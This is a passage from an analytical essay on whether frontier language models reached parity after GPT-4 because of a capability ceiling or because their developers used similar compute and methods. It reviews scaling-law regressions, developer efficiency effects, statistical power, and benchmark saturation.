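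Better methods can make up for having less compute. Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones with the same compute. His trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

### Model families with different efficiency

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, allowed for such differences from the start. They treated each family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, as having its own rate of turning compute into capability:

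S = θ log C + ν

*S* measures capability on the same scale for every model, and *C* is training compute. Each model family has its own θ and ν. A higher ν makes a family's models better by a fixed amount at any given compute, while a higher θ makes the family's lead grow with compute.

To find *S*, they looked for weighted combinations of benchmark scores that captured most of the differences between 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The best single combination, roughly an average over all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three combinations accounted for about 97%. So models that do well on one of these benchmarks mostly do well on the others, whoever trained them.

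Within each family, the main measure rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line explained over 90% of the variation. But a developer typically releases a family in only three to five sizes, and a line easily fits so few points. Across families, compute predicted capability poorly. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then used them to predict how 30 models trained with more compute would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions from *S* were accurate, and those from FLOP were much worse.

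Ruan and colleagues also expressed each model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP does as well as a Llama 2 model trained with 3 × 10²³ would, then its Llama-2-equivalent compute is 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This is effective compute inferred from scores, so using it to explain those scores would be circular, but it lets researchers compare models whose compute is secret. They predicted GPT-4's scores on two sets of multi-step tasks from weaker models' results, without any estimate of GPT-4's compute.

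Under this equation, equal compute gives two developers equal capability only if they also have the same θ and ν. Ruan and colleagues showed that both values differ between model families, but did not try to estimate how much of the difference is due to the developer, the date or the particular model.

### A regression on 809 models

The fullest attempt to separate these causes comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They left out reasoning models because their data did not include the compute such models use while answering. Their equation is

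ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

where *y* is the score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 90% to 93%. *C* is again compute, from the 6ND rule. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and so measures progress that all developers shared. ν is the developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title. ε is whatever is left, such as how well a particular training run went.

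Across all 809 models, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.789 (β). Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. At the same compute, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between those periods.

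They then divided the variation in scores among the causes, averaging over the orders in which the causes could enter the equation. Compute explained 32% of it, developers about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Compute's share is modest, given that a model at the 95th percentile of compute had used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. The Hugging Face leaderboard that supplied most of the models includes many modified versions of the same pretrained models, and Mertens and colleagues traced 770 of its entries to 211 base models. Each modified version is assigned its base model's compute. Much of the variation between individual models may therefore come from how people adapted Llama or Qwen, which is weak evidence of how OpenAI and Google compare.

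They repeated the regression on 122 models from ten major developers, then separately on the half of those models with less compute and the half with more. The table gives the slopes, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from their coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Points from doubling compute, at a 50% score | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
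|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 3.5 | 51 |

The larger models from major developers most resemble the models that caught up with GPT-4. Among these larger models, doubling compute raises a 50% score by about 3.5 points, very close to Denain's figure for GPQA Diamond. The range within two standard errors is fairly wide, from 1.8 to 5.2 points. The equation explains 61% of the variation in this group (R² = 0.61).

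The 7.5-fold gain is less certain. It falls to about twofold among the major developers, which is too small to distinguish from no gain, and rises to 51-fold among their larger models. The estimate is unstable partly because converting a gain in log-odds to a multiple of compute means dividing by the slope, and a small slope turns a modest gain into a very large multiple. The slope for larger models may also be too small, because random errors in compute figures flatten a fitted line, and the figures are least reliable for the largest closed models.

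### What compute explains at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They based it on two models, the top one in the first period and the top one in the last. For each model, they calculated each term's share of the sum of the equation's terms. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and 88% for GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

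Such a share depends on where we start counting, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if we count from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the percentages become 52% and 81% if we count from 10²² FLOP.

Compute in the data rose from 10²³·⁹ FLOP for Meta's model to 10²⁷·⁶ for GPT-4.5, about 5,000-fold. At 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase, this accounts for a gain of 2.9, more than the total gain of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than expected for its size, based on OpenAI's other models.

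This is good evidence that scores would not have risen so far without much more compute, but it doesn't show that compute explains the differences between rivals at one time, because a 5,000-fold change in almost any important input will outweigh the other causes. A fivefold difference in compute between two rivals accounts for about 0.55 log-odds using the slope for all models, or 0.33 using the slope for larger models. Developer effects and luck can easily be that large.

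Mertens and colleagues measured the variation in capability that they could not attribute to compute, date or developer, which may be luck. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this variation used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, enough to separate scores of 35% and 65%. Two models from the same company with the same compute could differ by this much.

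Results were similar on MATH Level 5. Compute's share of the top score fell slightly between the two periods, from 75% to 73%, while shared progress rose to an 11-fold efficiency gain and the 90th-to-10th-percentile gap widened to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics. Such a developer can outscore a rival with equal compute on one benchmark without being ahead in general.

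### Rivals with equal compute

The developer effects are the part of the regression that bears directly on parity, because they estimate how differently companies' models would score with the same compute at the same date. The table gives these effects for the larger models. Their zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between companies matter. The last two columns compare each company with Meta, which has the lowest effect in the table.

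| Developer | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | Expected score where Meta's model gets 50% | Extra compute Meta would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.028 (0.183) | 50% | none |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.080 (0.078) | 51% | 1.3-fold |
| 01.AI | 2.321 (0.209) | 57% | 4-fold |
| DeepSeek | 2.434 (0.201) | 60% | 7-fold |
| Google | 2.447 (0.216) | 60% | 8-fold |
| Microsoft | 2.485 (0.101) | 61% | 10-fold |
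| Anthropic | 2.612 (0.329) | 64% | 18-fold |
| OpenAI | 2.726 (0.346) | 67% | 31-fold |
| xAI | 2.830 (0.284) | 69% | 52-fold |

xAI leads Meta by 0.80 log-odds, or 19 points on a benchmark where Meta's model scores 50%. Doubling compute adds only 3.5 points, so Meta would need about 50 times as much compute to close the gap. If these estimates are right, compute had only a minor influence on how large models of the same period ranked.

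The estimates are not precise enough for that. If we treat the errors for xAI and Meta as independent, the gap has a standard error of 0.34, and two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.13 to 1.48. That range corresponds to between about twice and well over a thousand times the compute, before allowing for error in the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated their standard errors by grouping models by developer, and standard errors calculated this way are often too small when the sample has at most ten developers.

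Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI matter most for the question of who caught up with GPT-4. Their effects span 0.38, so with equal compute their models would score within about nine points of each other. OpenAI's effect is 0.11 above Anthropic's, a difference that less than a doubling of compute would cover. The standard errors are too large to tell whether the real differences among the four are larger or smaller than these estimates, so the results fit both rough parity and a lead of several points for any one of them.

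### Whose compute figures

The regression depends on knowing how much compute each model used, and the companies with the best closed models don't disclose it. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models, including large proprietary ones, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They call these estimates very uncertain but thought it better to use them than to leave out frontier models.

Errors in compute estimates bias the developer effect. The regression predicts a gain of 0.467 log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. If it uses ten times too much compute for a company's large models, their predicted scores will be 0.47 log-odds too high, and the company will seem less skilled by that amount. A worse problem arises if someone estimates a model's size partly from its scores. The regression will then find that compute predicts scores because the estimator already used the scores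 to predict compute.

The results depend heavily on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5. The higher estimate, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), is 190 times the one for GPT-4 and nearly nine times the one for Grok 3. Another estimate is about 3 × 10²⁶, and OpenAI has confirmed neither. With the lower estimate and the same coefficients, the top models' compute rose about 380-fold rather than 5,000-fold, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 log-odds gained. Compute's share of GPT-4.5's score falls from 88% to 78%, almost the same as Llama 2's 77%, so this calculation no longer supports the claim that the frontier became more dependent on compute. GPT-4.5 also goes from worse than expected for its size to better than expected.

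Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute still dominated at the frontier. The best model of the last period in this rerun is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% and is listed at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives that compute figure if *N* is all 671 billion of the model's parameters. Outside estimates that count only the parameters used on each token are about 20 times lower.

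With the correction, compute in the rerun would have risen only about fourfold from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, which accounts for roughly 0.5 log-odds at the slope of 0.789. The two models' scores imply a gain of 1.8, so compute would explain about a quarter of it. The paper gives the gain as 2.5, but the parts it lists add up to 1.2. DeepSeek was unusually efficient, so this one model shouldn't settle what drives the frontier, but the rerun is weaker support for the dominance of compute than it appears.

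The same overcount probably explains why DeepSeek has the smallest advantage of any major developer in the full sample, at only 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers. Among the larger models, correcting DeepSeek-V3's compute alone would raise its result by about 0.6 log-odds. If the other large DeepSeek models needed the same correction, DeepSeek's effect would pass xAI's and be the highest in the table.

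### The best score at a given compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high a developer can expect to score with a given amount of pretraining compute if the work after pretraining also goes well. They used about 5,000 existing results for open models and tested another 2,400 models, mostly adaptations of a smaller number of pretrained ones.

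For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute fall below. Their equation for this boundary is

q = y₀ + L·σ(a + b log₁₀C)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *y₀*, *L*, *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the data. They preferred the 98th percentile to the best score because single results can be freakish. One adaptation of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BBH, while the next best adaptation scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, though they mention training on the test questions as a common cause of such spikes.

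The boundary was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of later models that fell below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The table gives the boundary score at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | Tests | Boundary score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Yes |
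| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MUSR | Reasoning about stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |

Differences in dates explain most of the apparent contradiction between the stable boundary that Zhang and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro and the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found on the same benchmark. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, nearly all of the gain came between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024. The effect was 0.702 in the second period and 0.692 in the third. Zhang and colleagues' first period ends in June 2024 and their later ones are three months each, so they measured a time when, in both studies, models with the same compute had stopped improving much on MMLU-Pro.

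Their later tests support the same conclusion over a longer period. The 2,400 additional models came out between April 2024 and March 2026, after many changes in training methods. Except in mathematics, the best of them mostly stayed below the boundary the older models set.

Mathematics scores improved because developers got better at post-training. Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Two companies with equal pretraining compute should therefore score closer together on tests of knowledge than on tests of mathematics, at least while one is still learning the other's methods.

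Individual models scatter widely below the boundary. Among pretrained models, one with more compute often scored lower than one with less. The best post-trained scores at each level of compute followed a much more regular trend, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its score before post-training. This supports a weaker but more defensible argument for parity, that companies with equal compute can reach about the same score and will score alike if both come close to it.

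It is hard to judge from this data how likely a single company is to come close to the boundary, because the 98th percentile reflects many people's work on the same few models. On the leaderboard, 633 entries were adaptations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and only the best dozen or so would be near the boundary. A frontier company has far more skill than most of these people, but it can't afford hundreds of attempts at a pretraining run. Compute also made less difference to the check than one might expect. On later models, a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended 98% by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve.

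There is less evidence for closed models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to GPQA Diamond scores for frontier models whose compute is known, and it fit about as well as a more flexible curve. The curve's shape therefore seems to hold at the frontier, but the argument for parity mostly concerns models whose compute is unknown.

### xAI's data centre

The size of a company's data centres is often the only public clue to its compute. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If data-centre size determined capability, xAI should have the best model.

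Compute does not seem to have predicted capability across developers. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks, xAI's lag behind the trend of the leading models ranged from 11.5 months in April 2025 to one month that July. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on a similar index, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*.

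This is weak evidence against a link between compute and capability, because a data centre's power capacity only indicates roughly how many chips a company could run at once. A model's training compute also depends on how many of those chips were used to train it, for how long, and how close they came to their full speed. A data centre's size in September 2026 has no bearing on models that xAI finished in 2025.

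If the chips reach between 25% and 50% of their full speed, the run lasts between 30 and 90 days, and it uses between 30% and all of the data centre, the same building could have produced training runs that differ 20-fold in compute. With the slope for larger models, a 20-fold difference corresponds to about 0.6 log-odds, or 15 points at a score of 50%. This is three-quarters of the estimated gap between xAI and Meta, so an analyst who inferred Grok's compute from the size of xAI's data centre could create or erase most of that gap by choosing different assumptions.

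## Why parity fits both a ceiling and matched inputs

Better figures for each company's compute would remove some of this uncertainty, but equal scores would still be hard to interpret because two opposite explanations fit them. The models that caught up with GPT-4 may have reached a ceiling, where more compute of the same kind brings little or nothing. Or their developers may have used similar inputs, in which case a developer with ten times the inputs would have pulled well ahead.

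### Two curves that agree where the developers are

Each account describes a curve of capability against effective compute. Let *S* be a model's score in log-odds and *c* the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute, so that *c* goes up by 1 with every tenfold increase. If capability is still rising,

S = a + b·c

If there is a ceiling at some level of effective compute c*,

S = a + b·min(c, c*)

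The curves are identical up to c* and separate only beyond it. A reasonable value for the slope *b* is 0.467, which Mertens and colleagues estimated for the larger models of major developers. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling lies exactly at GPT-4's effective compute and that a model there scores 50% on some test. The curves then predict these scores:

| Effective compute, relative to GPT-4 | Score if capability is still rising | Score if there is a ceiling |
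|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 39% | 39% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6 times | 52% | 50% |
| 5 times | 58% | 50% |
| 10 times | 61% | 50% |
| 100 times | 72% | 50% |

Companies that all sit at GPT-4's effective compute should get the same score on either curve. If one of them has 1.6 times as much, the curves differ by two points, which differences between recipes can easily hide. The level at which the companies tie doesn't distinguish the curves either. Scaling laws predict loss, and none specifies in advance what MMLU score GPT-4's compute should produce. So *a* can take whatever value fits, and both curves can pass through the observed scores.

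A likelihood ratio compares the two accounts by dividing the probability of the observed scores under one curve by their probability under the other, so a ratio of 1 favours neither. Suppose six developers are at or beyond the supposed ceiling, their compute typically differs from the average by a factor of 1.6, and all other differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.4 log-odds. Even if capability is still rising, the typical ratio in favour of the rising curve is only about 1.15, which would move an observer from even odds to 53% confidence in it. If their compute typically differed from the average by a factor of ten, the ratio would be about 30 and the observer would end up 97% confident.

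### How many developers a test would need

An analyst could also plot scores against the logarithm of compute, fit a line across developers and test whether its slope differs from zero. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of detecting a slope where none exists and an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real one.

The number of developers needed depends on the slope *b*, on the spread *s* of the developers' compute, and on the spread *σ* of everything else that affects their scores. Both spreads are standard deviations, *s* in powers of ten and *σ* in log-odds. With *n* developers, the standard error of the fitted slope is about σ/(s√n). To meet both conventions, the true slope must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which is 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power. Solving for *n* gives

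n = (2.80·σ / (b·s))²

Suppose *b* is 0.467 and *σ* is 0.4, a value large enough to move a score from 50% to 60%. The test then needs about 144 developers if *s* is 0.2 and about six if *s* is 1.

A spread of 0.2 is realistic for the models that caught up with GPT-4. The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B have a spread of about 0.15. With that spread, the test would need 256 developers. The next table varies the assumptions.

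| Spread of compute (*s*) | Typical factor from the average | Developers needed | If other differences are 0.5 log-odds | If the slope is half as steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 144 | 225 | 576 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 64 | 100 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 23 | 36 | 92 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 23 |

The 0.5 column is probably closer to the truth. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between individual models, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds if the differences follow a bell curve. The last column covers diminishing but nonzero returns to compute. A slope of half 0.467 is also at the lower end of the range that the estimate's standard error allows.

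The formula comes from a simple approximation, which *Sample Size Calculations in Simple Linear Regression* (Guan, Alam and Rao, 2023) helps to check. Standard calculations assume that the analyst knows the spread of the predictor before collecting data. That is true when an experimenter chooses the doses of a drug, but an analyst of AI companies can't choose their compute. The paper derives the exact distribution for this case, assuming that the predictor follows a bell curve, and shows that the answer depends only on *n* and the effect size b·s/σ. A spread of 0.2 gives an effect size of 0.23. The paper's tables require 199 observations for an effect size of 0.2 and 91 for 0.3, so 144 is about right.

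Six is too low because the approximation ignores the error in estimating *σ* from the same data, which matters with so few points. At an effect size of 0.6, the largest that Guan and colleagues tabulate, the approximation gives 22 observations and their exact method gives 26. At an effect size of 1.17, which corresponds to a tenfold spread, the usual small-sample test needs about nine developers. With six, it would detect the slope only a little more than half the time.

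Even nine developers would be nearly the whole industry, since Mertens and colleagues counted ten major ones, and 144 is far more than exist. With six developers and a spread of 0.2, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.82, nearly twice the slope. An analyst would quite often find a flat or falling line even if capability were rising steadily with compute, so a flat line through the GPT-4-class models is no evidence of a ceiling.

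The test is even harder in practice because outsiders have to guess most companies' compute. If the true spread is 0.2 and the guesses are typically off by a factor of two, the errors reduce the expected slope to less than a third of its true value, and the number of developers needed rises from 144 to about 490.

Adding smaller models doesn't fix the shortage either. They are plentiful and vary enormously in compute, which is why regressions on hundreds of models find clear slopes. But both curves rise below c*, so a slope among small models is compatible with a ceiling above them. The extra spread in compute has to come from models trained with much more effective compute than GPT-4.

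### Diminishing returns or too small a step

Besides counting the models that had matched GPT-4, Marcus supported his case for diminishing returns by plotting MMLU scores for OpenAI's successive models. The scores rose sharply from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only slightly from GPT-4 to the new version of GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. He also pointed out that newer models still made up facts and made silly errors. He called the plot tentative evidence and conceded that a model scoring 85% can't gain another 30 points.

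His plot has time on its horizontal axis, and time matters here only if compute rose with it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much for GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knew of a comparable increase for GPT-4 Turbo.

Marcus himself quoted a figure that helps show what a rising curve would predict for those thirteen months. Objecting to Mollick's claim that AI capabilities double every 5 to 14 months, he noted that the study behind it had measured efficiency instead. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, thirteen months of better methods would triple effective compute with no increase in FLOP. With a slope of 0.467, GPT-4's MMLU score would rise from 86.4% to about 89%. This is only a rough guide because the slope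 comes from a harder version of the test, but a rising curve also predicts a modest gain.

Thane Ruthenis made a more elaborate argument on the discussion forum LessWrong around the end of 2024. He noted that better methods can substitute for size. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B had fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3 but performed at least as well as the original GPT-4. He put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same class, though Anthropic has not published its size. He reasoned that if new methods let a small model match an older one ten times its size, a GPT-4-sized model trained with those methods should perform like a model ten times larger than GPT-4.

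But no such leap had appeared by late 2024. The best models then, apart from those trained to reason at length, improved on the original GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ruthenis concluded that a further tenfold increase in size would bring at most an equally modest gain. On this view, better methods let developers match the best existing models with less compute, but not surpass them.

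He also relied on reports about OpenAI's next large model, then known as Orion. According to Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024), some OpenAI employees did not expect Orion to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor.

Ruthenis saw one other possible explanation, that small models did well because developers trained them on the outputs of larger ones. In that case, the new methods could not improve a GPT-4-sized model until someone had trained a bigger model for it to learn from. He thought this was hardly better, because larger pretraining runs would then be the only general way to make progress, and the Orion reports suggested that their results were disappointing.

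The argument holds only if gains from better methods carry over from small models to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes how such gains depend on scale as a central open question. It compares older and newer network designs at several amounts of compute and finds that combining improvements can yield a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. If a method saves 90% of the compute for a small model but 20% for a large one, results from Ruthenis's small models are weak evidence of what a GPT-4-sized model should have achieved.

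In December 2024, Vladimir Nesov thought that nobody had yet run the experiment that would show whether parity reflects a ceiling or matched inputs. In *What o3 becomes by 2028* (Nesov, 2024), he wrote that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Until 2024, he thought, nobody had a training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s, the next generation. At 40% of full speed, such a cluster could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, so the models that companies released in 2023 and 2024 had used at most about five times GPT-4's compute. Clusters of 100,000 H100s existed by late 2024, but he had not yet seen compute-optimal models from them.

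In his reply to Ruthenis, Nesov also disputed how much methods had improved. A small model trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal looks impressive for its size but does not use compute more efficiently. He guessed that better pretraining methods had made compute about three times as effective since GPT-4, so the best released models might have nine times GPT-4's effective compute. He expected companies to train with 250 times GPT-4's raw compute in 2026 and 2027.

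The two-curve model shows why a fivefold difference in compute is too small to judge by. On the rising curve, it adds 0.33 log-odds. If each model also deviates from the curve by a typical 0.4, the gap between two models varies by about 0.57 for reasons unrelated to compute. The model with five times the compute would then score lower than the other 28% of the time. This would happen about 9% of the time with 45 times the compute, and about 2% with 250 times.

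Nesov acknowledged a weak point in his reply. He estimated that the unreleased models then rumoured to be disappointing had 20 to 45 times GPT-4's effective compute. If the rumours and his estimate were right, those models were better evidence for a ceiling than any that companies had released. His cluster figures were also estimates, since companies seldom say which chips they used for a given model. But the figures explain the parity of 2023 and 2024 without a ceiling, and Ruthenis had no comparable evidence about the compute behind the models he found disappointing.

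Ruthenis returned to the subject in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. He assumed that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 about $5.5 million. He argued that if two methods give quite different returns, two arbitrary budgets should produce models of quite different ability, but these two models were about equally capable. One explanation he listed was that pretraining levels off near GPT-4's ability, whatever the method. Others were that the match was a coincidence, that DeepSeek trained on GPT-4's outputs, and that DeepSeek chose to improve its model until it matched GPT-4 and then stop.

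The replies made the coincidence less remarkable. One called it a selection effect, because people would have been discussing an earlier DeepSeek model instead if that model had matched GPT-4. Ruthenis's example also assumed that capability rises in proportion to spending, whereas on the rising curve it rises with the logarithm of spending. The sixfold difference in estimated compute between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 then amounts to only 0.36 log-odds, which an ordinary difference in training recipes could cancel.

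Selection also distorts the regression. A company with little compute attracts attention only if its methods are unusually good, so any list of models that caught up with GPT-4 includes efficient small runs and leaves out inefficient ones. This makes the fitted slope of capability against compute too flat, which an analyst could mistake for evidence of a ceiling.

### Tests near their maximum

Models can also tie because their scores are close to the test's maximum. Five times the compute raises a score of 50% by eight points on the rising curve, but a score of 90% by only 2.6 points. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the best realistic score is about 95%, and the gain from 90% shrinks to 1.3 points. Marcus guessed that MMLU's practical maximum might be 95%.

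MMLU has since run into this ceiling. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on it, and that the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer include it. The paper warns that a company may also leave out a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons. The ceiling was less of a problem in 2024, since GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 both scored below 90%.

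*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but well below that score. Only saturation supports the view that the test itself is producing the tie.

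But their index does not distinguish a ceiling from matched inputs. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical noise in that gap, and treats the best score so far as the maximum. Five models tied at 40% would therefore look as saturated as five tied at 92%.

The index also assumes a lot of noise, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating the results. MMLU's 14,042 questions then count as about 118. The gap between scores of 92% and 88% is about one standard error under this rule, and about eleven with the full number of questions. When the team used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. So the count of 29 depends heavily on this choice.

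If companies' models also tie on tests where they all score far below the maximum, a ceiling on the benchmarks is not causing the tie. Marcus looked for such a test and chose Connections, a word puzzle in *The New York Times*. He thought bright people could solve 90% or more, and models were nowhere near that. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo improved on GPT-4 only modestly. This is evidence against a ceiling as the reason for OpenAI's slow progress. It is weaker evidence about parity between companies, because all the models he described came from OpenAI.

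### Copied methods and outputs

Companies can end up with matched inputs by copying each other's methods, which gives them similar effective compute. Copying the leader's outputs, however, helps only the followers, who would then bunch just below the leader even if capability were still rising steeply with compute.

Lasting differences in efficiency between companies that can all study one another's products would count against this explanation. Mertens and colleagues report such differences, which account for up to 34% of the variation in scores in their samples of major developers. The company effects stayed similar when the researchers tracked time by quarter or by month instead of in three long periods. They conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

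That is fairly good evidence against complete copying across the industry. But the estimated effects for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI are too close together and too uncertain to show whether any efficiency gap persists among them, so copying could still explain their parity.

### Similar sizes to limit serving costs

In July 2024, Willison (2024) shared the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the best models were converging on GPT-4's abilities, competing on speed and price, and becoming smaller and faster. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies with similar customers and chips might settle on similar sizes.

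Fixing a model's size also creates a ceiling, because extra training tokens do not reduce the model-size term A/N^α in Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. If companies all chose the same size, their models would level off together, although a larger model would still do better.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated model sizes from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of the cost of running such systems on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, compared with about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion.

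Erdil gave several reasons for the change. Demand jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more tokens. Developers also used large models to teach small ones. Models that reason at length produce many more tokens per answer, which makes cheap tokens more valuable. He expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

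Erdil's own figures suggest that models of very different sizes can perform alike, in which case similar size can't be the reason. On a quality index he cites, the best open models were Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from earlier the same year, is almost six times the size of Llama 3.3. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, the size term alone produces a loss gap of about 0.037 nats between models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, with either set of constants. That is roughly the effect of a tenfold difference in compute at GPT-4's scale. Better data or later training must have made up the difference.

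Serving costs could still explain why nobody released a much larger model in 2024. If they do, the absence of such a model is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because companies would have stopped at a size their customers could afford whether or not a larger model would have been better.

### Abilities that companies had not yet brought out

One reply to Ruthenis suggested that companies may not have known how to use what larger models had learned. If each larger model needs new post-training techniques, such as ones that teach it to operate a computer, a company that reuses the old ones will see little improvement, even though the larger model has learned more. The larger model's scores would then match those of smaller rival models, and the company would seem to have hit a ceiling.

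*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes a related suspicion about xAI's Grok 4. It says the model had more pretraining data than any before it but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people blamed missing improvements in xAI's methods. This explanation is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the right techniques have yet to arrive. A fair test would give a large and a small pretrained model the same new post-training. If the large model gained no more than the small one, and this kept happening as techniques improved, unused abilities would become an unlikely explanation for parity.

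## What happened when training compute rose

A model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should score clearly higher than GPT-4 if capability was still rising with compute, and about the same if it had reached a ceiling. OpenAI provided the first good test when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

### GPT-4.5 beside GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest and best for chat, and a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training. It gives no figure for size or compute. Epoch AI estimates that training used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 times its estimate for GPT-4 and about ten times the speculative figure for GPT-4o, though other estimates for GPT-4.5 differ widely. Fortune (2025) reported outside guesses of up to four or five trillion parameters.

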